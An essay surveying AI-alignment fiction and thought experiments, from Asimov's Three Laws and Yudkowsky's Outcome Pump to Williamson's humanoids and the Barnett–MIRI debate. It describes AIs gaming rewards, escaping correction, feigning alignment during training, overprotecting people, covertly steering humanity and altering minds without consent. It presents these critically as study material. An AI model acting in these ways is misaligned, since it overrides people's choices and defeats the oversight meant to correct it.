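# Fiction about AI alignment and the problem of teaching machines human values

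## Stories about machine values and the ideas they use

Fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) alignment includes short stories, novels, parables and forecasts written as stories. In these works, a powerful agent tries to help people, or to do what they ask, and may cause something nobody wanted. The agent is usually a machine, though some well-known examples use genies, golems or aliens. Science-fiction magazines published robot stories of this kind in the 1940s. Since 2006, a small circle of writers who also debate AI safety has produced many new ones, often to make a point in that debate.

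### Alignment, and why rules fall short

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want or what is good, rather than something that only resembles it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) cites an early statement of the problem by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1960 that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want.

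In one household example, the designers of a cleaning robot want clean rooms, but looking under every rug and sofa takes time, so they judge the robot on visible dirt alone. Pushing dirt under the sofa then earns the same score as removing it, and a robot that learns from those scores may well learn to hide the dirt. One proposed remedy is value learning, in which the machine infers what people value from their behaviour, speech or text, so nobody has to write the values down for it. Such a robot might watch a family clean, see that they lift the rug but step around a half-finished jigsaw, and infer what matters to them.

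The ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use the term "top-down approach" for writing values down as explicit principles. Drawing on their work, Gabriel and Ghazavi say this works only if someone can state the right principles, a programmer can express them in code, and following them amounts to acting well. The standard illustration is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and he built plots around conflicts in applying them. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two. The ranking settles some conflicts between laws, but it can't settle which of two drowning people a robot should rescue if it can save only one, because both rescues fall under the same law.

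Someone also has to choose the rules. Designers can use their own moral beliefs, which may be mistaken, or look for principles that the public shares, which Gabriel and Ghazavi describe as hard to find. Replacing the rules with a number to maximise does not help either. Researchers trained one program to maximise its score in *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles, hitting obstacles and collecting points, without finishing the race.

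All of this depends on what the machine should be aligned with. An instruction can differ from the intention behind it. Someone who tells a machine to "get rid of the mess" may not want it to throw away a jigsaw puzzle. What a person intends at one moment may also differ from the preferences their choices reveal over years. Instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so a machine could follow any of them faithfully and still make things worse. Much of the fiction explores one of these problems. King Midas's wish for a golden touch, for example, was granted exactly as he stated it rather than as he intended it.

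The technical literature often leaves "values" undefined. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The 82% figure probably reflects how the papers were chosen, at least in part, because the reviewers started from four influential papers about training AI systems on human feedback and collected later work that cited them. Annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, which is modest for a question of that kind. Even with a generous allowance for error, most of these papers try to align machines with something they do not describe. A novelist has less room to leave values undefined, because the plot has to show somebody living with the machine that results.

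### Four forms and what they ask of a reader

The same idea about machine values can appear as a science-fiction story, a parable, a thought experiment or a scenario. Readers often fail to distinguish these forms, although each requires a different kind of belief.

A science-fiction reader is meant to accept the story's invented world while it lasts, and then to judge whether people and machines would act as they do in it. Accepting the premise doesn't commit the reader to any view about real machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose stories come up throughout this subject, makes this point at the start of *The Baby-Eating Aliens* (2009), the first part of his novella "Three Worlds Collide". He calls it the story of an impossible outcome, in a future where AI never worked, and the strange values in it belong to aliens.

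A parable is a short story meant to convey one lesson. The forum post *AI Fables* (2023), by a fiction writer using the name Bard, defines the fable in much the same way and gives tales of djinn and golems as examples. These tales teach that a servant can do precisely what we tell it to and still not do what we want. The lesson applies to AI only if real AI systems resemble the djinni in this respect, and commenters under the post disputed whether they do. One argued that stories about a literal-minded genie belong to the time before deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, when it still seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. In this commenter's view, nobody now knows how to give a very capable system a particular wish that will last as the system becomes smarter. Another replied that the stories still show why the wish has to be right, and that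 control may yet prove possible.

Philosophers use thought experiments to test a principle against an imagined case. A thought experiment includes only the details that bear on the principle, and its characters seldom have names or histories. The reader has to accept the stipulations, however far-fetched ("suppose the machine is never wrong"). The reader also has to trust a moral reaction to a situation that no one has ever been in, which is harder than accepting the stipulations.

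A scenario is a dated, detailed story of how AI development might go, meant to be plausible as well as illustrative. The best-known recent example is "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. A commenter under *AI Fables* who was running a scenario project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, said the project aimed to describe a complete chain of events from roughly the present day to catastrophe. The reader has to accept every link in the chain and its timing, so a scenario, unlike a parable, can turn out wrong on a particular date.

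These labels matter in practice. In 2023 news outlets reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a simulated US Air Force test, and another commenter under the same post shared the report as a "great AI fable". Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the officer who had told the story, then said that he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force had run no such simulation.

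### The forums where many of the stories appeared

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, writers and forum readers who work on or discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Two websites shaped its early years. According to AI Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list called SL4 around 2001 and grew frustrated with its members' reasoning. He withdrew to work on AI safety directly but made less progress than he had hoped. He then set out to teach the reasoning skills he thought this work required, hoping to find and train other researchers. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement and how to avoid them.

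LessWrong, a community forum with the same concerns, followed in 2009. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, it started with the Sequences, the long series of daily posts that Yudkowsky had written. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to early March, but the post "About Less Wrong" in LessWrong's own archive is dated 23 February, so February is more likely. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, then fell so far that some users declared the site dead. A team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it on new software in 2017.

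*Parables & Fables*, LessWrong's list of fiction posts, includes "A Fable of Science and Politics", which Yudkowsky published on 23 December 2006, about a month after Overcoming Bias opened. It also includes Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), Richard Ngo's "The King and the Golem" (2023), and animated films of several of the older stories.

Yudkowsky wrote stories partly because he was trying to teach a skill. LessWrong's fiction page opens with his motto, "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience." Yudkowsky (2009), in *Rationalist Fiction*, complained that readers can't learn to do what Sherlock Holmes does, because Holmes finds the right clue as if by magic. He wanted fiction that met three conditions. The hero's abilities come from training that other people in the same world also have. The author tells the reader some of the principles. The reader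 watches the hero apply them at the moment of decision, not in an explanation afterwards. He could think of only two authors who had met all three conditions, A. E. van Vogt and Marc Stiegler.

The term "rationalist fiction" has since broadened to cover stories written by or for LessWrong readers, usually to show a way of reasoning or a problem about values. Many of these stories would fail Yudkowsky's test. In the introductory note to his own "Three Worlds Collide", he says he wrote it to illustrate some points in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

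Writers also had practical reasons to use fiction. No machine of the kind that worried them existed in 2007, so anyone who wanted a concrete case had to invent one. Dillon, in *The Function of Stories*, a survey across several disciplines, lists simulation as one of the purposes stories serve besides entertainment, along with communication and passing on social knowledge. Yudkowsky has also said that he finds fiction easier to write than exposition, because a character can use an idea whose prerequisites an essay would have to explain. Stories also reached new readers. In *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, the novelist Peter Watts told his own readers that Overcoming Bias was sometimes dry, but he recommended the novella with delight while it was still coming out in instalments.

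Sheon Han (2024), a critic who had read the rationalist blogs for years, accepts in *Rat Traps* that a story can change a belief when evidence alone does not. But he finds that Yudkowsky's later essays misuse storytelling. They feature imaginary societies with convenient properties and friends who ask exactly the question the author is ready to answer. The objection applies to any story with a lesson, since the author controls what the characters say and how their world works.

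The early arguments were made in essays as well as fiction. In 2008, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues held a long debate on Overcoming Bias about how suddenly a self-improving AI might overtake everyone else. The stories appeared alongside the essays and had many of the same readers.

### The main works

The table gives the works that matter most for the subject. For stories posted on the forums, the date is that of the post.

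| Date | Work | Author | Form and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | Robot stories, collected in *I, Robot* | Isaac Asimov | Science fiction; robots bound by the Three Laws, which "Runaround" (1942) first set out in full |
| 1947 | "With Folded Hands" | Jack Williamson | Science fiction; robots that protect people from all harm |
| Written 1994, online 2002 | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Roger Williams | Novel; an all-powerful computer under Asimov's laws |
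| 2005 | "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" | Nick Bostrom | Parable; about ageing and death, not AI |
| November 2007 | "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Parable and thought experiment; a device that grants wishes literally |
| May 2008 | "That Alien Message" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Parable; fast minds studying a slow world |
| January 2009 | "Failed Utopia #4-2" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Short story; a happy world that its inhabitant did not want |
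| January–February 2009 | "Three Worlds Collide" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Novella; three species with incompatible moralities |
| 2010 | *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | Ted Chiang | Novella; people bring up digital beings over many years |
| 2012 | "Friendship is Optimal" | Iceman (pseudonym) | Fan fiction; an AI that satisfies human values, with ponies |
| 2014 | "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows" | Nick Bostrom | Parable; sparrows plan to raise an owl before they know how to tame one |
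| 2016 | *Crystal Society* | Max Harms | Novel; a robot whose mind is a group of competing goals |
| April 2025 | "AI 2027" | Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors | Scenario; a dated forecast with two endings |

### Three questions

The moral of these stories is often less obvious than it looks, because a plot can support several and its author may have intended only one. "Three Worlds Collide", for example, has two endings, and its readers disagreed about which was the happy one.

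The writer of a story decides whether its machine fails or succeeds, so readers need some reason from outside the story to think that real systems would behave the same way. Yudkowsky argued against treating invented events as evidence in an essay he published in the same year as his parable about wishes. LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)*, an index of posts that discuss fiction, includes the essay.

The same index includes an essay by Timothy Underwood on when fiction can change the world. A story that is a poor guide to AI can still bring people into the field or shape how researchers and politicians imagine AI. It may also affect language models, which learn from large collections of text that include fiction about AI.

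## Machines that follow instructions literally

A machine obeys literally when it does exactly what an instruction says and ignores what the speaker left unsaid. Storytellers described this problem long before anyone built such a machine. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, without making an exception for food, and then could not eat. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), an old man wishes on a dried paw for two hundred pounds. Machinery at the factory where his son works then kills the son, and the firm pays the family that amount in compensation.

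The Midas story is a closer model for AI than Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", because Midas's wish goes wrong although nobody means him any harm. In Jacobs's story, a holy man cursed the paw to teach people not to meddle with fate.

Suppose a woman tells a robot, "Get my mother out of the house." If the robot stays where it is, it has disobeyed. If it carries out the neighbour, it has misunderstood, perhaps because it can't tell two elderly women apart. If it drops the mother from an upstairs window, it has followed the order literally, moving the right person to the right place, because the order didn't say to keep her safe. Better eyesight would prevent the mix-up with the neighbour. AI researchers still argue about whether a better grasp of what people mean would keep the robot from dropping the mother.

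### "Runaround" and the ranking of rules

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, built the plot on a conflict between the lower two of his Three Laws of Robotics.

Two engineers on Mercury, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps their station cool enough to live in. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool, but Speedy doesn't come back. The men find him running in circles around the pool, acting as if drunk.

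Speedy circles because the Second Law (obey orders) conflicts with the Third Law (protect yourself). Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law acts on Speedy only weakly. Shmoop's study guide *I, Robot "Runaround" Summary* explains that Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law because he is an expensive model. A gas near the pool can damage him, which triggers that law.

In Asimov's robots, each law produces a "potential", something like a force. The order pulls Speedy toward the pool equally hard wherever he stands, while the danger pushes him away harder the closer he gets. He therefore advances when he is far from the pool and retreats when he is close to it. The two forces cancel out at one distance, and all the points at that distance form a circle around the pool. *I, Robot Part Three Runaround* (2012), a blog post on the story, quotes the dialogue in which Powell and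 Donovan work this out.

In an example with invented numbers, the order pulls Speedy with a strength of 2, and the danger pushes him back with a strength of 200 divided by the distance in metres. The forces balance at 100 metres. If Donovan had given an order ten times as strong, Speedy would have circled at 10 metres.

The engineers first try to drive Speedy home with chemicals that create a new danger near him, but he moves away and settles into a new balance. Powell then walks out into the heat, where he will die unless the robot rescues him. The First Law (protect humans) "instantly becomes paramount", according to Fandom, a fan-written encyclopedia. Speedy breaks out of the circle and carries Powell to safety. The men send him out again to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he does.

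Asimov's robots weigh their laws against each other, so a strong reason under a lower law can hold off a weak reason under a higher one. This keeps a costly machine from wrecking itself over a trivial errand, but it also makes Speedy's deadlock possible. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have obeyed the order and walked into the gas instead of circling. He might never have come back, and the men would have lost both the robot and the selenium. Anyone who ranks rules for a machine has to choose between a strict ranking, where even a weak reason under a higher rule overrides everything below it, and a weighted one, where somebody has to choose the weights and may choose them badly.

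Nothing in the Three Laws would have stopped Donovan from avoiding the trouble altogether. He told Speedy that they needed selenium and where to find it, and left out that both men would die without it. With that one fact in the order, the First Law would have sent Speedy through the gas on the first trip. Powell's walk into the heat gives the robot the missing fact in a form it can't overlook. (A First Law this strong has dangers of its own once robots start protecting people from every risk.)

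### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, a device that isn't conscious and can't take instructions in English. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so its owner only lives through a history in which it did. The device never breaks the laws of physics. If the owner asks for something too improbable, the device breaks down before that happens.

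The owner can also grade outcomes using what Yudkowsky calls the future function, which gives each outcome a probability of being reset. An outcome's final probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by its probability of not being reset. In his example, a fair coin has a 99% chance of a reset if it lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails, so the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

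In the parable, the owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in. The owner holds up a photograph of her, and the device's scanners match it to her body. The future function makes a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air, moving it rapidly away from the centre.

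The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which is meant to rule out any future the owner would hate. Every future function makes a reset almost certain if the owner presses it. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and kills him. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. The button doesn't make the Pump corrigible, because a future in which the owner can't press it counts as a success.

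Some invented numbers show how the device settles on the explosion. Suppose that, left to chance, an explosion that throws the mother clear has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a rescue has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and that she has no other way out. The owner asks only that she be out of the building. The chance that the Pump delivers the explosion is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.00001) = 10/11, or about 91%.

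The Pump only discards the futures in which she stays inside. An explosion is more likely than a rescue because explosions are ten times as common among the futures that remain.

Fire crews rescue people from buildings far more often than gas explosions throw them clear. If the chance of rescue is 1 in 100, and a rescue is a hundred times likelier than an explosion, the same wish leads to the explosion only about 1% of the time. But the owner in the parable also rewarded distance. Suppose the Pump resets 99.9% of the rescues, because they leave the trapped woman close by, and none of the explosions, because they carry her far away. The chance of the explosion is then back to about 91%. So the danger depends on how strongly the device selects, as well as on what the wish leaves out, and a gentler setting could make the Pump fairly safe in a city with a good fire service.

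Yudkowsky next imagines the owner trying to repair the wish by forbidding futures in which the building's materials are spread over too large a volume. Now the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. In the invented example, if such a fall has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and the chance of rescue is again 1 in 100,000, the fall accounts for about 83% of the remaining probability once the explosion is forbidden.

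A third version of the wish parodies the Open-Source Wish Project, which drafted elaborate wishes meant to leave a genie no loopholes. The wish defines "mother" by genes and birth and specifies the nearest burning building. It forbids exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting for the fire to burn out so that a rescue worker can remove the body. Each clause blocks one disaster that the owner foresaw. If the owner kept adding clauses, the wish would eventually become a table of the owner's judgments on every possible course of events.

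Even that wish specifies only where she ends up, and the owner cares about much more. A rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that doesn't. A giant purple monster could carry her out, which would terrify her but be better than leaving her in the fire. A wormhole could drop her on a desert island, alive but cut off from everyone she knows. Yudkowsky raises questions that the words "out of the building" don't answer, including whether the owner would accept the death of the family dog, the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor to save her, and whether it would matter if she had only eighteen months to live anyway.

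The wish sounds safe because people don't consider plans they would find appalling. Yudkowsky compares this to a mistake in biology. Some early biologists thought only of the solution they would have chosen themselves, and argued that selection in favour of small subpopulations would make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed this selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

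### Why the wish keeps growing

The parable supports the claim, called complexity of value, that human values have many parts and nobody can compress them into a short rule without losing something that matters.

1. A powerful device can reach a stated goal by routes that the person who stated it never imagined.
2. Telling the acceptable routes from the terrible ones takes that person's judgement on everything a route might affect, including health, fear, friendships and other lives.
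3. Those judgements don't reduce to one thing, such as happiness or reproductive success.
4. A complete description of them is therefore long. Yudkowsky puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the judgements. He grants that it is finite but denies that it is small.
5. Nobody can predict which of the judgements a particular route will call on.

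In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes," Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that already shared that morality would have little need for instructions.

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that losing a single part of human values can ruin the whole. A civilisation that lost boredom but kept every other human value might replay one perfect experience for ever, and one that lost consciousness might flourish with nobody there to enjoy it. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 retelling, makes the point with a cake recipe. A cook doesn't have to tell another person to leave out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, but a mind without human common sense would need an endless list of exclusions.

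Losing boredom or consciousness would be a large loss, though, and these examples were picked for their effect. They don't show that a slightly wrong account of human values would usually be disastrous. An early commenter under Yudkowsky's parable gave a reason to doubt that it would. A genie asked for a long life might have to choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. It could easily misjudge which one the wisher prefers, but the wisher would barely mind. The wisher would mind very much being turned into a fungal colony, and a genie could easily guess that. Mistakes about preferences tend to matter little when the preferences are hard to work out. This is a good reply to the idea that a genie needs every detail, but a weaker one to the worry that it might miss a whole kind of value, since a genie that knows nothing of boredom won't treat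 a future without novelty as a hard case.

Another commenter questioned what follows from the fact that no wish is safe. He recalled some young merchants who won federal money to revive their shopping district with lighting, landscaping and a fountain. When the work was done, their landlords raised the rents and the merchants had to move out. He argued that any action can backfire like this, and people still have to act. If his mother were in the fire and he had no other way to get her out, he hoped he would use the Pump. That seems right for one desperate person and one building, but a bad policy for a device that affects everybody.

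*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety may not require a machine to want the same long-term outcomes as people. The essay puts most weight on an AI rejecting opportunities for "rogue behavior", much as a decent person refuses to do certain things whatever they might achieve. The AI's motives for refusing needn't resemble human ones, provided they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. In the fire example, a robot that would never throw a person anywhere doesn't need an opinion about Bach. The Pump can't have a rule like that, because it takes no actions and only selects among histories. The essay acknowledges that its answer doesn't resolve all the standard worries, and "Runaround" gives one reason for caution, since rules about conduct can conflict too.

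A complete copy of somebody's morality might also fall short. Conitzer, a computer scientist, asks what human instructions could mean to a superintelligent AI, leaving aside whether it would take them too literally. The AI would probably have options that no person could have imagined, and human concepts would fit those options badly. He points out that he can't give a direct example, because any option he could describe is one a human has thought of. If he is right, some of the judgements the AI would need don't exist yet, so it couldn't copy them from anyone.

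### Knowing and caring

Human judgement is complicated, but by 2023 a programmer could have a machine consult it without describing it in full, much as a person can tell someone to look something up in an encyclopedia without reciting the whole book. That October, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this counted against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded.

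Barnett distinguished the task of specifying a function that rates good outcomes above bad ones, about as reliably as an ordinary person does, from the task of making an AI pursue whatever that function rates highly. He argued that people at MIRI had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, had brought the first within reach. It usually gave sensible answers when people asked it which outcomes were good. He also wrote that "GPT-4 literally executes your intended instructions in practice." In his view, complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn human values, because nobody can program them in by hand.

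Barnett cited as evidence a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI described a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares remarked that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". Barnett expected that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at a task like that.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. Getting human values into an AI's preferences, he wrote, "is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model", and MIRI had always meant the preferences. He argued that complexity matters because nobody has a reliable way to put anything into an AI's preferences, and large, intricate things are harder to put there than small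 ones. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could exist but give no reason to think it can. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the parable, writing that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all!" and complaining that people were misrepresenting it.

Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting ignorant machines, and his post disclaims that accusation more than once. He accepted as reasonably accurate another participant's summary of his position, that a programmer can now roughly specify human values with a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. A critic replied that code that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody would think it solved anything. Defenders of Barnett's view called the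 comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model built into the system can use everything the system knows.

The commenters also argued over why it should be harder to make an AI care about human values than to make it understand them. One defender of MIRI's view said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. False beliefs about chemistry will make an AI fail at chemistry, but indifference to human welfare need not. A critic answered that training can penalise anything the trainers choose, including bad behaviour. The defender then imagined an AI whose makers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. If the AI really wanted to calculate digits of pi, and believed that producing diamonds for its makers was the best way to do so, it would behave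 as intended throughout training, and nothing would correct its preferences.

The diamond example is a strong argument about training, but it doesn't depend on complexity of value, because "maximise diamond" is a short goal and the problem is just as bad. If training is the real difficulty, the parable of the burning building is a poor way to explain it, because the Pump pursues exactly the goal its owner enters.

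MIRI's earlier writing gives some support to both sides. In its technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI distinguished knowing from caring years before GPT-4. It warned that building a system that can work out the intended goals is not enough, noting that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraceptives. In the next paragraph, MIRI called it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, the difficulty that Barnett thought language models had eased. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early. In the same discussion, he said that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal its designers train it for.

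Some readers understandably mistook the parable for one about machines that lack common sense. *Value is Complex and Fragile* told newcomers to picture an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump and said that a mind that hadn't evolved alongside humans "wouldn't know what not to do".

A year after his 2023 post, Barnett said that careless wording had helped people misread him, but he kept to his main claim. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected an AI to carry out a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme, and that language models don't usually treat instructions that way. LessWrong users reassessed the post in a review of the site's 2023 writing, and the results appeared in February 2025. One reviewer thought the whole community had changed its mind, and that in 2007 its members had believed nobody could safely extract even approximate human values in a convenient form. Another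 called the parable "glorious" and kept reading it as a story about AI, citing the "Death of the Author", the idea that a writer's intentions don't settle what a text means.

Applied to the Pump, Barnett's proposal would have a language model rate each outcome instead of measuring the mother's distance from the building. The model would reject the explosion and the fall from the window, so the owner would no longer need a long string of patches. But the Pump would then favour whatever the model rates most highly, including futures in which the model is wrong, perhaps because smoke hides an injury from the scanners. Such futures stay about as rare as before if the Pump selects weakly, but it will find them if it selects very strongly, as it found the gas main explosion. GPT-4 did very little searching of this kind when it answered a request in a conversation. Its good behaviour is real evidence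 that people can now convey what they want, but much weaker evidence about a system that searches far more widely for ways to score well.

Vojta Kovarik, a participant in the 2023 discussion, accepted that language models already cared about people's preferences. But he wrote that the important thing had always been getting powerful AI systems to care "robustly", so that they would still care under much stronger optimisation. He said language models that users could not trick into breaking their rules would change his mind, provided the models had no extra filters on their inputs or outputs.

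## When a pleasant outcome is not a good one

A machine that searched widely for futures people would rate highly would find some in which their lives had gone well, and others in which it had changed or deceived them until they gave high ratings to lives they would once have refused. An outcome is pleasant if the people affected feel satisfied, and good if it is worth wanting, whatever theory of worth one holds. Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome can be pleasant without being good. Hedonists think that pleasure and freedom from pain are all that make a life go well for the person living it, so they see little to object to in a pleasant outcome that stays pleasant.

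### Four ways to satisfy someone

Suppose an eighty-year-old widower walks along a cliff path every morning, and his worried daughter asks a household robot to make him content to stay at home. The robot could put an electrode in his brain and switch on deep satisfaction. This is wireheading, which means producing the feeling or signal of success directly, without the success itself. The robot could also lock the front door, which is overprotection. It could give him a drug that removes his wish to walk and then satisfy the wishes he has left. Or it could get him to agree to stay in by falsely telling him that the path has fallen into the sea.

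The lock doesn't affect his mind, so he can still complain. The lie doesn't change his wishes, but it gives him a false belief that his consent depends on. The drug changes what he wants. With the electrode, it no longer matters what he wants or believes, because he will feel satisfied whatever happens to him.

Larry Niven's "Death by Ecstasy" (1969) is an early story about wireheading. A detective finds an old friend starved to death in a rented room, smiling, with a wire running into the pleasure centre of his brain. He was murdered, but his death passes for suicide at first because people in that future do die this way. Niven was building on real experiments. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a current into their own brains, and some pressed it hundreds of times an hour. Later work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggests that such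 currents may make an animal want more without giving it much pleasure, so a wirehead's life might not be pleasant.

### Protection without permission

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), small black robots called humanoids open a shop in the town of Two Rivers. They follow one rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Underhill, who sells an older and clumsier kind of robot, finds that they want his business. They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work any more. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him but declines to punish him. It explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

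The humanoids commit no crimes and never lose patience. Their sales booklet shows a woman at a typewriter, then the same woman on a beach while a humanoid types, and they deliver the leisure it promises. But they treat almost everything people enjoy as a risk. Underhill's daughter, who was going to be a musician, gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the humanoids do.

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built them so that nobody could misuse them, which also means that nobody can correct them. The two men try to switch off the Prime Directive from a distance and fail, and the humanoids then operate on Sledge. According to Writing Atlas's summary of *With Folded Hands*, they say that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. He wakes up cheerful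 and remembers nothing of his old life. On the drive home, Underhill tells the humanoid at the wheel that he is perfectly happy, so that it won't operate on him too, and he sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do. Galaxy Press interprets the folded hands as a sign that fighting back is futile, and notes that they symbolise obedience and submission.

The humanoids begin by overprotecting people and end up altering their minds. They turn to surgery because their protection makes people miserable and the Prime Directive, as they understand it, requires people to be happy. In a survey of Two Rivers, both men would say they were satisfied, but only Sledge would mean it, and he has lost his memory and his life's work. Williamson said in a 1991 interview that the feeling in the story came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in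 a crib for too long. He felt overprotected by "people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them." The humanoids are hard to resist for a similar reason, since they mean nobody any harm.

Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that the Prime Directive makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws in far fewer words. Asimov drew a much milder conclusion from them. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four enormous computers called the Machines run the world economy under the Three Laws, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces too much, and a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to ban the movement.

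The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines already allow for disobedience, so the errors must be deliberate. The Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. They believe that humanity would suffer without them, so they arrange minor setbacks that reduce their opponents' influence, while harming each person as little as they can. They don't explain this because doing so would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds it horrible, but Calvin answers that it may be wonderful, since people can now avoid every conflict.

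Asimov gives Calvin the last word, and he leaves readers less to regret than Williamson does. People have lost their say in their own future, but they are prosperous and don't know what they have lost. Calvin's best argument is that they never had much say, because they were always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces they didn't understand. She is partly right, but the Machines, unlike the weather, have demoted the people who campaigned against them. Those critics would be the most likely to notice if the Machines were wrong about what is good for humanity.

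### Every wish but one

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer governed by the Three Laws learns to control matter. Its designer, Lawrence, meant it to protect and obey people, and it does. It cures Caroline, an old woman dying of cancer, and makes her young again. It then rebuilds the universe as a simulation it can run more efficiently, in which people can have almost anything they ask for. Because of the First Law, they can't die permanently. Caroline hates this, and she becomes famous for dying in elaborate and painful ways, though the computer always brings her back.

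She eventually finds Lawrence, and together they argue the computer into a contradiction. If its protection has harmed people, the First Law both requires and forbids that protection. The computer breaks down, and the two wake on an Earth with no other people. They have children, who have to have children with one another, and the family lives with illness, hard work and death.

The novel presents this as a recovery of something real, and readers are meant to regret the centuries in which nothing anyone did had lasting consequences. But much of Caroline's complaint would disappear if the computer let people die when they asked to. The rest, that a life without danger or need has no point, is her judgement about her own life. Other people in the simulation seem to like it well enough, and she and Lawrence end it without asking them. If it was wrong for a machine to choose a way of life for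 everybody, it is hard to see why it would be right for two unhappy people to do so.

### Consent that a machine works for

In Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a programmer named Hanna builds an AI to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. Aware of the dangers, Hanna forbids the AI to alter anyone's mind without that person's consent. The AI, which players call CelestAI, finds a way to copy human minds into the game, where they live as ponies for as long as the AI can keep running. The process destroys the original brain, so CelestAI has to persuade people to agree to it.

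CelestAI gets even more right than the humanoids do. It learns what each person enjoys, including hard work and difficult puzzles, rather than giving everyone the same comforts. It also finds or creates friends to suit each person. The new ponies aren't wireheads, because their satisfaction depends on what they do and whom they know. Lonely and sick people have good reasons to accept its offer.

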